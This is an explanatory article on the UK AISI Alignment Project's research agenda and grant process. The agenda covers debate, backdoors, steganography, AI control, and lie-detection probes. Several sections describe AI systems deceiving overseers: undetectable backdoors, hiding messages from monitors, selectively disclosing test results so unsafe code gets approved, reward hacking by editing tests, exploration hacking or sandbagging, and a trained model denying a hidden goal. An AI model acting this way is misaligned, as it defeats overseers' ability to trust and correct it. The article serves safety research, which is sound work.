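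A commenter on *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that £15 million "doesn't seem huge" and was presumably less than Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in a year. This is consistent with Transformer's comparison, which counted only technical alignment and oversight, because Open Philanthropy also funded other AI safety work. Irving called the field under-resourced, which suggests that he would have liked more money too.

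The forum commenter was also surprised by how theoretical and broad the research agenda was, with topics such as information theory, game theory and cognitive science. The agenda was broad because the alignment team planned to recruit from other fields.

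## The research priorities: mathematics, computer science theory and economics

The fund's research agenda lists the questions that AISI wanted outside researchers to answer. AISI released it on the fund's website and as a series of forum posts. Stastny, Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Research Areas in AI Control (The Alignment Project by UK AISI)*, contributed the part on control, dated 1 August 2025. The agenda divides the subject by academic discipline, so that a cryptographer or an economist can go straight to the questions in their own field. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* has eleven areas, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical:

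1. Information theory and cryptography
2. Computational complexity theory
3. Economic theory and game theory
4. Probabilistic methods
5. Learning theory
6. Evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning
7. Cognitive science
8. Interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model)
9. Benchmark design and evaluation
10. Methods for post-training and elicitation
11. AI control

According to the forum introduction, The Alignment Project, AISI deliberately favoured areas it thought safety researchers underrated. Many of the questions concern debate because AISI's own team had worked on it, and AISI warned readers not to take length of coverage as a sign of importance. It also invited projects not on the list, as long as they addressed one of the fund's two main questions.

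The first five areas are mostly mathematics, and AISI looked for mathematicians. Nine days after the launch, Irving (2025) posted *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* on a chat forum for users of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. He wanted more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and software verification to work on safety, including people who had never worked on it before.

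Sorting the questions by discipline makes this kind of recruitment easier, but it spreads some problems across several areas. Backdoors appear under both cryptography and complexity theory, with the same central question in each. Three of the five areas include the problem of finding the circumstances in which a model would behave maliciously. A researcher who reads only one page could easily miss the overlap.

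### Information theory and cryptography

People usually monitor an AI system by reading what it writes. This offers little protection if the system can hide messages in ordinary-looking text (steganography). It also fails if the system has a backdoor, a hidden change that makes it misbehave when it receives a particular input. UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* examines how much a system can hide in principle. Researchers can use information theory to measure how much information a message carries, and cryptography to show that some tasks are too hard for anyone with realistic computing power.

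Cryptography has so far helped attackers more than defenders. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, now one of the fund's advisers, and her colleagues showed how to plant a backdoor that users cannot detect, assuming a standard cryptographic problem is hard. Their method needs a network with an unusual mathematical structure, and AISI asks whether a more general method exists.

The central open problem AISI poses is to find a natural class of functions that is "efficiently defendable" but not "efficiently learnable". A class is efficiently defendable if a defender with realistic computing power can recognise the trigger when it arrives. It is efficiently learnable if someone can reconstruct any function in the class, with high accuracy, from a realistic number of examples. Learnable functions are easy to defend because the defender can learn a clean copy from ordinary examples, which almost never include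 the trigger, and then look for inputs where the copy and the original disagree. Large AI models are probably too complicated to reconstruct, so a defence that depends on learnability would not work for them.

Another approach is to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) describes a method that Goldwasser and three colleagues published in 2025. The method replaces one question to the model with several related ones. Suppose the clean model computes a linear function f, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. A user who wants f(x) picks r at random and runs the model on x + r and r. If the arithmetic wraps round like the hours on a clock, each of these inputs is completely random. An attacker who corrupted one input in 1,000 then has at most a 0.2% chance of affecting the answer, even if x is the trigger. The method also works for simple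 polynomials, but a language model is far more complicated than either.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) considers attackers who can only tamper with the training data, so the model has to learn the backdoor from examples. If the rule that activates the backdoor is efficiently learnable, then under the paper's assumptions a defender can reconstruct the rule from no more examples than the attacker used. This result does not cover an attacker who writes the backdoor directly into the model. Like the 2025 method, it also leaves AISI's question open, because both defences rely on something simple enough to learn.

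Steganography is difficult to detect for a different reason. Traditional tests compare a suspicious message with innocent ones, but nobody knows what a model's innocent reasoning looks like. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) instead compares how useful the message is to two readers. The "receiver" may know a secret code, while the "sentinel" is a trusted model of similar ability that does not know it.

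If a piece of reasoning raises the receiver's score on some programming tests from 40% to 70%, but raises the sentinel's only from 40% to 45%, the "steganographic gap" is the difference between the two gains, 25 percentage points. Five-sixths of the useful content was therefore available only to the receiver. In controlled experiments, the gap varied systematically with the strength of the encoding. But the result depends on the choice of sentinel, because if the sentinel is simply a worse programmer, ordinary expertise will look like a secret code.

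### Computational complexity theory

Supervising advanced AI resembles the interactive proofs that Goldwasser helped invent. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* is about when such supervision can work, when it is provably impossible, and how large its errors can be.

Many of the questions concern prover-estimator debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed in 2025 as an answer to obfuscated arguments. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator, and a debate between them runs as follows:

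1. Alice answers a question, and Bob estimates the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice splits her claim into a few subclaims and says whether Bob's estimate was too low, too high or about right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. If they imply a different probability for the main claim than he gave before, Alice gains if she predicted the direction of the change and loses if she predicted the opposite.
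4. Alice picks the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is most wrong, and they repeat the process with more reward at stake.
5. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

If Alice obfuscates her argument, Bob's error shrinks with each round. When she hides one false subclaim among ten, he gives each a 10% chance of being false, so his estimate for the one she picks is probably off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, his error falls to about one percentage point.

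An honest Alice can win only under two conditions. First, she must be able to correctly answer every subclaim she uses, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* calls provability. The second condition is stability, which the paper measures with a number ρ. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × ε of changing.

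*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates stability with a drug that two-thirds of published studies support. If there are 60 studies, 40 are favourable, and 10 of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4%, even if the errors are coordinated, so ρ is 4. For a 60-step proof that fails if any step fails, ρ is 60.

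The reward grows by a factor of ρ each round, so an honest Alice who finally catches Bob in an error gains more than she lost earlier. This means that training on unstable arguments can take a very large number of debates. With five rounds and ρ equal to 4, training needs on the order of 4⁵, or about 1,000, debates to produce a useful signal. With ρ equal to 60, it would need nearly 800 million.

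If a dishonest Alice uses an unstable argument, Bob can still defeat her on average, but he needs more computing power than she does. The theorem's bound on how much more includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. AISI asks whether anyone can remove one of the bound's factors, which depend on the number of rounds, the number of subclaims, the stability of the argument and the permitted error. If not, it wants a proof that Bob cannot succeed with less computing power.

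AISI also asked whether the paper's definition of stability was the right one. It was not, and this made the main theorem in the early version wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and are co-authors of the version dated July 2026. The corrected definition limits the overall probability that each subclaim is wrong, whereas the old one used probabilities that depended on the other subclaims.

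AISI also asks whether debate could guarantee honesty, which it regards as a weaker property than correctness. The theorems offer no guarantee for problems that have no perfect answer, so debate could produce any answer to them. AISI would like a guarantee that the model at least gives its best guess. Under its rough first definition, an honest model can make mistakes, but no small computation using the model's own abilities can tell its right answers from its wrong ones much better than chance.

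Debate also takes up the judge's time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how much of a debate the judge has to read. In one version, Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to a step that he thinks is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice and checks only that step. For a computation with a million elementary steps, the judge reads about 23 bits, 20 to identify the step and 3 to check it. For every problem that efficient debate can solve, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. However, this result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, an assumption that prover-estimator debate was designed to avoid.

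### Economic theory and game theory

Employers and regulators often depend on people who know more than they do and have their own interests. Economists have studied these relationships for decades, and UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* applies their methods to AI systems whose aims may differ from ours. One of these methods is information design, the study of how someone chooses what to reveal in order to influence a decision.

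Suppose an AI system writes 100 pieces of code, of which 30 are safe. A human overseer approves a piece if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be safe, and the AI's objective is to get as many approvals as possible. The AI cannot lie, but it chooses which test results to show her according to a fixed rule that she knows.

If she learns nothing, she thinks each piece is 30% likely to be safe and approves none. If she learns everything, she approves the 30 safe pieces. But the AI can choose tests that all 30 safe pieces pass, along with 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. A piece that passes is then exactly 50% likely to be safe, so she approves all 60, including the 30 unsafe ones.

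In general, the AI lets a share s of the unsafe work pass. The overseer approves whatever passes as long as

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7s) ≥ 0.5

The largest s that satisfies this is 3/7, or about 43%, which gives an approval rate of 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. No other rule gives a higher rate, because the overseer's estimates must average 30% over all the work and are at least 50% for everything she approves, so she can approve at most 0.3/0.5, or 60%, of it.

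If an unsafe approval does as much harm as a safe one does good, her 30 bad approvals cancel out her 30 good ones, and she gains nothing even though she reasons perfectly throughout.

The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published this model in 2011. AISI asks what people can do when they know that a misaligned AI is trying to deceive them, and whether they can design rules that make it worthwhile for the AI to reveal more, for example by limiting the form of its messages. It also asks how much the answer depends on the model's assumptions, such as that the overseer never makes mistakes.

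One possible rule is a stricter standard. If the overseer could commit to approving only work that is at least 90% likely to be safe, the AI could get at most 0.3/0.9 of its work approved, or about 33 pieces, of which only about three would be unsafe. She would have to keep to this standard even for work that was 80% likely to be safe, which she would otherwise want to approve.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. An overseer would have to work out a real system's disclosure rule from its past behaviour, and the rule might change. Developers can also retrain a system if they dislike what it reveals, whereas most economic models treat a person's aims as fixed. AISI points out that a system that knows it is in training may choose what to reveal to avoid being changed.

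AISI also asks how this freedom to choose affects debate. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) give a partial answer in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. They study an older form of debate in which the judge accepts a debater's probability estimates if they are close enough to the truth. A debater can shift each estimate slightly without losing, and use the shifts to convey information about something unrelated to the question. Each shift conveys very little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The judge may therefore be influenced on another matter even while reaching the right verdict. Holland and colleagues propose an extra check for persistent shifts, but it makes more work for the judge and only limits the strategy they studied.

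Mechanism design is the study of what rules an overseer could set so that self-interested agents do what she wants. In a well-known 2015 result, Gabriel Carroll showed that when an employer does not know everything a worker could do, the best contract pays the worker a fixed share of the output. This result assumes that the worker cannot severely harm the employer. AISI does not want to assume this about AI, and asks what the best arrangement would be if sabotage were possible.

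Bergemann, Koh and Morris have a grant from the fund. Their paper *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) studies an AI whose aims and abilities are both unknown. It assumes that a capable model can deliberately fail a test but a weak one cannot fake success. A developer tests the model and then decides which actions to allow.

In their simplified example, the value of testing depends on how ability and alignment are related. If more capable models are also better aligned, the developer can do as well as if she knew everything about the model. She gives more freedom to models that show more ability, so a capable model has no reason to hide it. If more capable models are worse aligned, she wants to restrict them more, so they pretend to be weak. Testing is then useless, and the best she can do is allow every model the same actions. Bergemann and colleagues do not establish which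 case applies to real models, which a developer would need to know before relying on such tests.

### Probabilistic methods

Some failures are too rare to find by testing. If a model passes a million random tests without a harmful response, the results show with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about three in a million. A billion uses could still produce about 3,000 failures. A system that acts to avoid detection might also misbehave only in the rare cases where it predicts it will succeed.

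UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* takes its main question on this subject from Wu and Hilton. In 2025 they asked how researchers can estimate the probability that a model's output has some property, given the model and an exact description of the inputs it will receive, when that probability is too small to measure by random sampling. They also provided benchmarks for comparing methods. AISI asks for new methods that do well on these benchmarks, and asks whether the same work could help find the inputs that cause harmful behaviour. One difficulty in practice is that nobody can write an exact description of everything the public might ask a chatbot.

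The complexity area includes a related idea, the "heuristic argument". A mathematician may make a good estimate without a proof by assuming that two quantities are unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. AISI would like a formal version of such reasoning that a computer could check, even if no person could follow it.

A second set of questions concerns Scientist AI, a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a system that explains the world and states its uncertainty but does not pursue goals. The proposal trains a model to produce each explanation in proportion to its score, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning tends to push a model towards the highest-scoring answer. If three explanations score 6, 3 and 1, the model should give them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, so less likely explanations do not disappear. AISI notes that researchers have no efficient way to check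 whether a trained model's proportions are right, because they cannot easily calculate the correct ones for a realistic problem.

The last part of the area is about language, because an AI system can use vague wording to hide a weak step in an argument. AISI asks for ways to gradually formalise ordinary arguments, for example by numbering the claims and defining the main terms, so that a person or a program can check how the claims fit together. This could also help with debate, where Alice has to split her argument into separate claims.

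### Learning theory

Training checks a model's behaviour only on the training examples, and many different rules can fit the same examples. For example, the formulas y = x and y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) give identical results when x is 1, 2 or 3, but when x is 10, the first gives 10 and the second gives 514.

The same thing can happen with an AI agent that pays a firm's bills. Suppose that in training, every genuine invoice had an order number and no false one did. An agent that learned to pay for goods that had arrived would get a perfect score, and so would one that learned to look for an order number. But the second agent would also pay a false invoice if somebody put an order number on it.

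UK AISI's *Learning Theory* calls the tendencies that decide between such rules "inductive biases". They come from choices such as the network's design, the method that adjusts its weights and the order of the training data. AISI worries most about a model that behaves well in training but pursues harmful goals afterwards, and it asks which design choices make this more or less likely.

A theory of training dynamics would describe how a model changes as it learns. A physicist can predict when water will boil from its temperature and pressure, without following each molecule. AISI hopes that a few measurements could similarly describe a network with billions of weights. A developer could then predict whether a training run would recover from corrupted data, which settings would lead to harmful behaviour, and perhaps at what size a model would start to show signs of deception. This would let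 the developer change course before paying for the whole run.

Researchers can predict a model's average error fairly well from its size and the amount of computing used to train it. But the two invoice agents have the same training error, so predicting error does not reveal which rule a model has learned. The local learning coefficient, which estimates how complex a model's current solution is, may be a more useful measurement. A sudden change in it might show that the model had moved from one rule to another. AISI asks whether such measurements can predict changes in honesty as well as in ability.

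AISI asks whether learning theory can be used to detect when a model has reached a local minimum, where no small change would improve its training score. This open question is especially important for debate. Proofs about debate usually describe an equilibrium, the point at which neither debater can do better by changing strategy, so they apply only if training gets close enough to one. Even a reliable test for local minima would not rule out exploration hacking.

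Recent theory has also found a difficulty with robustness, the property that small changes to the input rarely alter the output. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* notes that efficient learning algorithms can return a different kind of function from the one they are trying to learn. The learned function may not be robust even if the correct one is and the two agree on nearly every ordinary example. The paper examines whether learning efficiently sometimes requires giving up robustness.

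### What theorems can show about trained networks

The guarantees for prover-estimator debate apply to any set of strategies that Alice might use, whether or not she is a neural network and however that network is built. Unlike tests of present models, the theorem would therefore also cover models that nobody has made yet.

The conditions are demanding, however. In a debate with five rounds and ρ equal to 4, an error parameter of 1% guarantees that Alice is right more than 95% of the time at equilibrium, but only if provability and stability each fail on no more than about two questions in a million. Training must also bring the debaters' payoffs to within a margin of equilibrium nearly as small, on a scale where the final round is worth up to 1. It is hard to see how anyone could confirm that debates in ordinary language meet these conditions. The theorem also assumes that the final human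 judgement is correct.

Another problem is that the proof shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. It builds the strategy step by step, and each step uses the correct answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain. Real training would have to find a similar strategy without those answers. AISI suspects that the exponential step is unavoidable and asks for a proof or a counterexample.

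*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests looking at Alice's average payoff as a partial check. If it stays above a known threshold, training has succeeded, but only if Bob plays well. If Bob were weak or holding back, Alice could earn a high payoff with wrong answers.

Impossibility results may not apply to the models that training produces in practice. Goldwasser's undetectable backdoor shows that no general test can rule out a backdoor in every network, but it does not show that ordinary training produces networks with such backdoors. AISI raises the same doubt about steganography. The strongest known methods for hiding messages seem to need longer calculations than a language model performs for each word, and it is unclear whether training would lead a model to learn them.

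The economic models depend on a different idealisation, that an AI system has stable preferences. Bergemann and colleagues argue that an auctioneer can design a good auction without knowing how the bidders' brains work, and that people can treat an AI as if it had preferences whenever its choices are consistent. They expect commercial pressure to make AI systems more consistent. Until then, a model whose preferences change between conversations could behave well under the rules in one and badly in another.

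The theory may help researchers design experiments even where its conditions do not hold. The debate paper recommends that experimenters let Alice choose which claims to examine, ask Bob only for reasonable uncertainty, and reward Alice for predicting the direction of his errors. They can test each feature on existing models without first showing that the theorem applies.

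## The research priorities: experiments on models and on human judgement

The rest of the agenda depends more on experiments, with people or AI models, than on proofs. It covers several assumptions behind the theorems, such as that judges are reliable and that training converges. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* also lists AI control among these areas.

### Cognitive science

Developers train AI models partly on human opinion. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The reward model then scores the much larger number of answers the AI system produces in training. If the raters share a mistake, the reward model learns that mistake too. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* lists limited attention, prior beliefs, faulty reasoning and "moral blind spots" among the possible causes, and asks how developers could design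 the rating process to reduce the damage.

Suppose raters score two answers out of 10. The first is plain but correct and deserves a 7. The second is polished but contains a mistake and deserves a 6. Each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, so a single rater prefers the correct answer only 59% of the time. Averaging the scores of 100 raters cancels out most of the random error. The standard deviation falls to 0.3 points, and the group prefers the correct answer 99% of the time.

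Now suppose every rater also overrates polished writing by 2 points, so the second answer gets an 8 on average. A single rater still prefers the correct answer 41% of the time, but a group of 100 does so only 1% of the time, because averaging their scores reduces the random error and leaves the shared bias unchanged.

Reward models have the same weakness. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that neural networks can tolerate many random labelling errors, but that standard training does not remove errors that all push in one direction, and more data may not help. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) tested a system that combined several AI judges. The system also tolerated some noise in simulated human ratings, but it became much worse at predicting preferences when half of the ratings were consistently distorted.

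AISI asks whether giving more weight to confident raters would help. In the example, it would help only if the raters misled by the polished answer were less confident than the others.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a study with 507 human judgements. Two copies of an AI model debated little-known scientific developments, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. Individual judges were right 41% of the time before the debate and 58% afterwards. When a single AI system argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve. Groups did best when the researchers weighted their votes by confidence, which raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. This supports AISI's idea, but the groups were still wrong about a third of the time on questions where guessing would be right half the time.

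AI judges gained much less. Carro and colleagues gave some panels of identical models the same false belief, and majority voting preserved the error. Increasing the panels from three judges to seven made no significant difference, much as adding raters does not correct a bias they share.

Debaters can also exploit human biases deliberately. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to each read a debate about a detective story and name the culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or a strong first impression, without changing the facts of the story. On average, this moved judgements 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side accused the right person.

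The researchers used only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. But training also selects for whatever sways the judge, so this is a reasonable test of what a debater might learn to do. Neither experiment used prover-estimator debate, which AISI would like researchers to try with human participants.

### Evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning

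In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The score is only a substitute for what the developer wants. For example, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that AI systems often learn to edit software tests so that the tests always pass, instead of fixing the software. Researchers call this reward hacking.

When developers notice an AI system cheating on a training task, they usually repair the task. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* warns that this probably leaves the cheats that are harder to notice. If a task has ten loopholes and developers close the eight obvious ones, training can still reward the other two. AISI asks for a theoretical model of this process that could predict whether AI systems would develop increasingly complex cheats.

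Debate is one possible defence. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an AI judge decided the rewards. A debater that addressed the judge unopposed learned tricks such as impersonation and announcing that "The judge is convinced". Letting a second debater criticise the answer and the first one reply partly compensated for a weak judge. A weakened judge that saw the answer, criticism and reply produced nearly the same accuracy as a stronger judge that saw only the answer and criticism. Even with debate, the judges became less reliable as training went on.

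A model could also undermine its training by holding back, which is called exploration hacking. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, and the training method compares each score with the average. If one attempt scores 1 and the others score 0, the average is 0.125. The successful attempt is 0.875 above average, so training makes similar attempts more likely. If the model knows the solution but never tries it, all eight attempts score 0 and training has nothing to reinforce.

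Such a model's scores level off as if training were complete, so a guarantee for fully trained models, like the one in the debate safety case, would not cover it. The developer therefore needs separate evidence of how well the model could have done. AISI suggests giving a trusted model many attempts at the same problems. If the trusted model solves a problem 2% of the time, it has about an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. If a more capable model does worse than this after thousands of attempts, it may be holding back. This method gives only a minimum, because a model could reach that level and still hide abilities that the trusted model lacks.

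Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, deliberately trained models to hold back on certain tasks. Some of these models resisted further reinforcement learning on those tasks while they kept their other abilities. The researchers then found three countermeasures that worked:

- A second AI model could distinguish deliberate failures from those of genuinely weaker models by reading only their outputs.
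- Small random changes to the weights temporarily improved performance on the suppressed task, but made ordinary performance steadily worse.
- Training on examples of good answers restored the hidden ability, in some cases within ten steps and in others after about 100.

Jang and colleagues acknowledge that these were fairly easy cases because their models reasoned openly about underperforming. The third countermeasure also needs good answers to copy, which developers may not have for problems that people cannot solve. The researchers found that some of the most advanced models of the time could explicitly reason out a strategy for underperforming when they had enough information about their training, but showed little tendency to act on it.

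An AI system could do harm even while earning full marks. Many tasks have several correct solutions, and a misaligned system could choose the one that is easiest to attack later. Its choice among 16 equally good ways to write a program could also carry four bits of hidden information. Training the system to choose randomly among good solutions might prevent this. AISI asks whether existing methods for encouraging variety could produce this randomness, and suggests a contest in which one team tries to exploit the choice and another tries to prevent it.

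### Interpretability

A neural network processes text by calculating large sets of numbers, called activations. Researchers can record these while a model lies and while it tells the truth, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the two. UK AISI's *Interpretability* asks whether such methods would still work on more capable models, and whether there are "universal lying mechanisms", internal processes that an advanced AI system would have to use to deceive people.

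*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly notes that a probe works well only if something consistent happens inside the model whenever it lies. If a model uses one process to lie about facts and another to lie about its goals, a probe trained on the first kind of lie may miss the second.

Researchers have no highly capable model that is known to hide dangerous goals, so they have to test detectors on substitutes. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) at AISI used two kinds in *Did you lie?*. They prompted 31 models of very different sizes to lie about facts the models knew, and trained 13 other models to conceal something. One of the 13 had learned that the user was a woman. It used feminine word forms when it translated her sentences into French, but denied knowing her gender when she asked.

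The translations matter because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. A model that has learned to call the sky green might believe it, or might be repeating a trained response. Cooney and colleagues examined seven earlier families of test models and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. Some of the failures that researchers blamed on detectors may therefore have involved models that were not lying.

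All four detectors did better on prompted lies when the models were more capable, but three did much worse on trained lies. The table gives their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | What it uses | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
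| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations when the model answers a question such as "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | How likely the model is to answer yes or no to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The fourth detector, an AI judge that read the model's written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. However, the researchers had selected cases where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which gave this judge an advantage.

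Four months later, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, reported much better results from probes. The researchers used probes that read several layers of the network at once, and 163,016 transcripts. They tested seven of AISI's models and one of their own. On five of the eight, the probes had at least a 90% chance of scoring a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest denial. The two best activation-reading methods in AISI's study had averaged about 75% on this measure, though with somewhat different questions. But a much simpler method, comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny lying, did about as well as the new probes on these models.

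Another difficulty appeared in the model that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained themselves, which secretly promoted a fictional cloud company to business customers but behaved normally with free users. When a business customer asked about this goal, the model denied it, and the probe caught 94% of these lies while wrongly flagging 2% of honest answers. When a free user asked, the model gave the same denial, but the probe flagged only 2% of these denials. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to free users. An auditor who tested it only as a free user would probably have missed the hidden goal.

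Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 answers are lies, and a probe catches 94% of lies and wrongly flags 2% of honest answers. It would catch 94 lies but flag 1,998 honest answers, so fewer than one alarm in 20 would be real.

A developer can train a new probe for each new model on the same examples. But these examples have to be lies that people can already identify, and the detector is most needed for lies that people miss. A model might also learn to evade the detector if developers used it in training, even by accident. Cooney and colleagues did not test this, and their results on larger models cover only prompted lies.

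They distinguish two uses for lie detectors. One is to help auditors decide where to look, and an imperfect detector can already do this. The other is to support a claim in a safety case, for example that there is at least a 95% chance that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. They conclude that current detectors are far from reliable enough for such claims. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes also target only statements that the model believes are false, so they might miss the misleading but true statements that matter for the debate safety case.

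Interpretability also includes attempts to detect when a model knows that it is being tested, which one of the funded projects studies.

### Benchmark design and evaluation

Researchers cannot directly measure how well an oversight method works on problems that nobody can judge, so they have to use problems with known answers and artificially weaken the judge. One option in UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* is to hide some of the AI system's actions from the judge. For instance, the judge might see a finished program but not the commands the agent used to edit the tests.

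Hiding information from a judge may be a poor substitute for testing one who has all the information but does not understand it, since debate had so far helped mainly when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Carro and colleagues relied instead on a difference in ability, and suggest that this partly explains why their AI judges gained so little. They also cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which found a benefit only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A benchmark that hides information could therefore make debate look more useful than it would be with a system that simply understands more than its judge.

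*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites an earlier comparison of oversight in four games, including debate. Debate was the most successful at a given gap in strength between the overseer and the supervised system, but all four methods became less successful as the gap widened.

AISI also wants a benchmark for reward models that judge research advice. A computer can check a sum or run a program, but it may take months to find out whether a suggested experiment was worthwhile. AISI asks that scores not simply rise as models get better at tasks that computers can check. Otherwise, a higher score might only mean that the model was more capable, not that anyone had learned to supervise it better.

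Such a benchmark would need correct answers, which would probably come from experts. If the experts shared a mistaken view, a model would lose marks for being right. Software errors can also distort results. Cooney and colleagues found one in the code of an earlier lie detector, which was reported to catch at least 96% of lies with a 1% false alarm rate. After they corrected the error, it caught 73%.

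### Post-training and elicitation

A language model first learns from large amounts of text, and developers then shape how it behaves through further training, called post-training. Elicitation means getting a model to use what it already knows. UK AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* covers both. One of its main subjects is consistency training, which replaces human labels with the requirement that a model's answers be consistent with each other.

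*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced the version on which AISI's questions build. The method starts with a set of unlabelled statements and searches for a way to mark each one true or false that meets two conditions:

1. The labels must not contradict one another. If "the answer is 12" is true, "the answer is not 12" must be false.
2. The model must be able to predict each label well from the other labelled statements.

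With the second condition alone, the method could mark everything true, since that pattern is perfectly predictable, but the first condition prevents this. Developers can then train the model on the labels. On tests of mathematics and factual accuracy, training on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones. The researchers also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without any human labels, and it performed about as well as a version trained with human supervision.

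Logical consistency still leaves many possible sets of labels. There are about a million ways to label ten pairs of contradictory statements true or false. Requiring exactly one true statement in each pair leaves 1,024, of which only one is correct. The method chooses among these by predictability, so it may select any pattern that the model can easily recognise, whether that is truth or agreement with a particular person or political party.

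Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that this can happen in practice. They tested several label-free methods on public political statements, and most sorted the statements better by political leaning than by accuracy, even when the prompt was about accuracy. The methods also did worse when nearly all the training examples had the same correct label, as they might in a search for rare malicious code. A third difficulty was questions without a correct answer, such as those about political opinions, where a good method should express uncertainty.

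No method handled any of the three difficulties reliably. Combining several methods, or adding training on easier problems with known answers, helped only partly. Canavan and colleagues tested a variant of the original method that needs less compute, and used older and smaller models than Claude 4 Sonnet, so the original might do better. But a developer without correct labels would have trouble noticing a failure, because the wrong labels would still be consistent with one another.

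AISI raises the more basic question of whether checking small groups of answers is enough to make all of a model's answers consistent. Suppose a model claims that Ann is older than Beth, Beth is older than Clare, and Clare is older than Ann. Any two of these claims are compatible, but the three cannot all be true. A similar circle of 100 people would pass every check that covered 99 or fewer of the claims. For most real questions, the model would also have to work out which other answers were relevant.

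Even complete consistency would not guarantee honesty, because a misaligned model could tell a false story without contradicting itself. AISI asks whether consistency training could correct a model that starts out misaligned, and warns that some of these methods might cause misalignment.

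## August 2025 to February 2026: how applications were chosen and on what terms

Researchers had six weeks, from 30 July to 10 September 2025, to apply for a grant. As in AISI's Challenge Fund, applicants first sent a short expression of interest, and shortlisted applicants then wrote a full application with help from an AISI expert. The Alignment Project allowed four weeks for that help, compared with the two weeks typically allowed by the Challenge Fund.

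Suppose a university mathematician wants to prove a new result about debate. She needs to hire a postdoctoral researcher (someone who recently finished a doctorate) and pay for cloud computing.

### Who could apply

AISI required lead applicants to have an employment contract with an eligible organisation for the whole grant. A university was eligible if its country's main research agency could fund it, and a non-profit was eligible if it was registered as one. Companies could apply on different terms. Applicants could be of any nationality and work in any country, but AISI checked each organisation's registration and finances.

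The employment rule prevented most doctoral students from leading a project, though they could work on one. AISI told applicants that it welcomed independent researchers, whom the rule would otherwise have excluded, and would usually pair them with an organisation to manage the grant. Setting up a new organisation was less attractive, because *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* rules out funding legal and registration fees.

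AISI invited applications from "everyone", including people just beginning to explore alignment. But when asked about career changers with little research experience, it said approval was less likely without evidence of successful work "in the field". If "the field" meant alignment, mathematicians and economists new to it would lack that evidence. AISI later funded economists and physicists, so it probably accepted a good record in the applicant's own discipline.

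One person could submit several proposals if they were distinct and the applicant had time for all of them. Ben Van Roy of Stanford, for example, is on two of the funded projects, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

### The expression of interest

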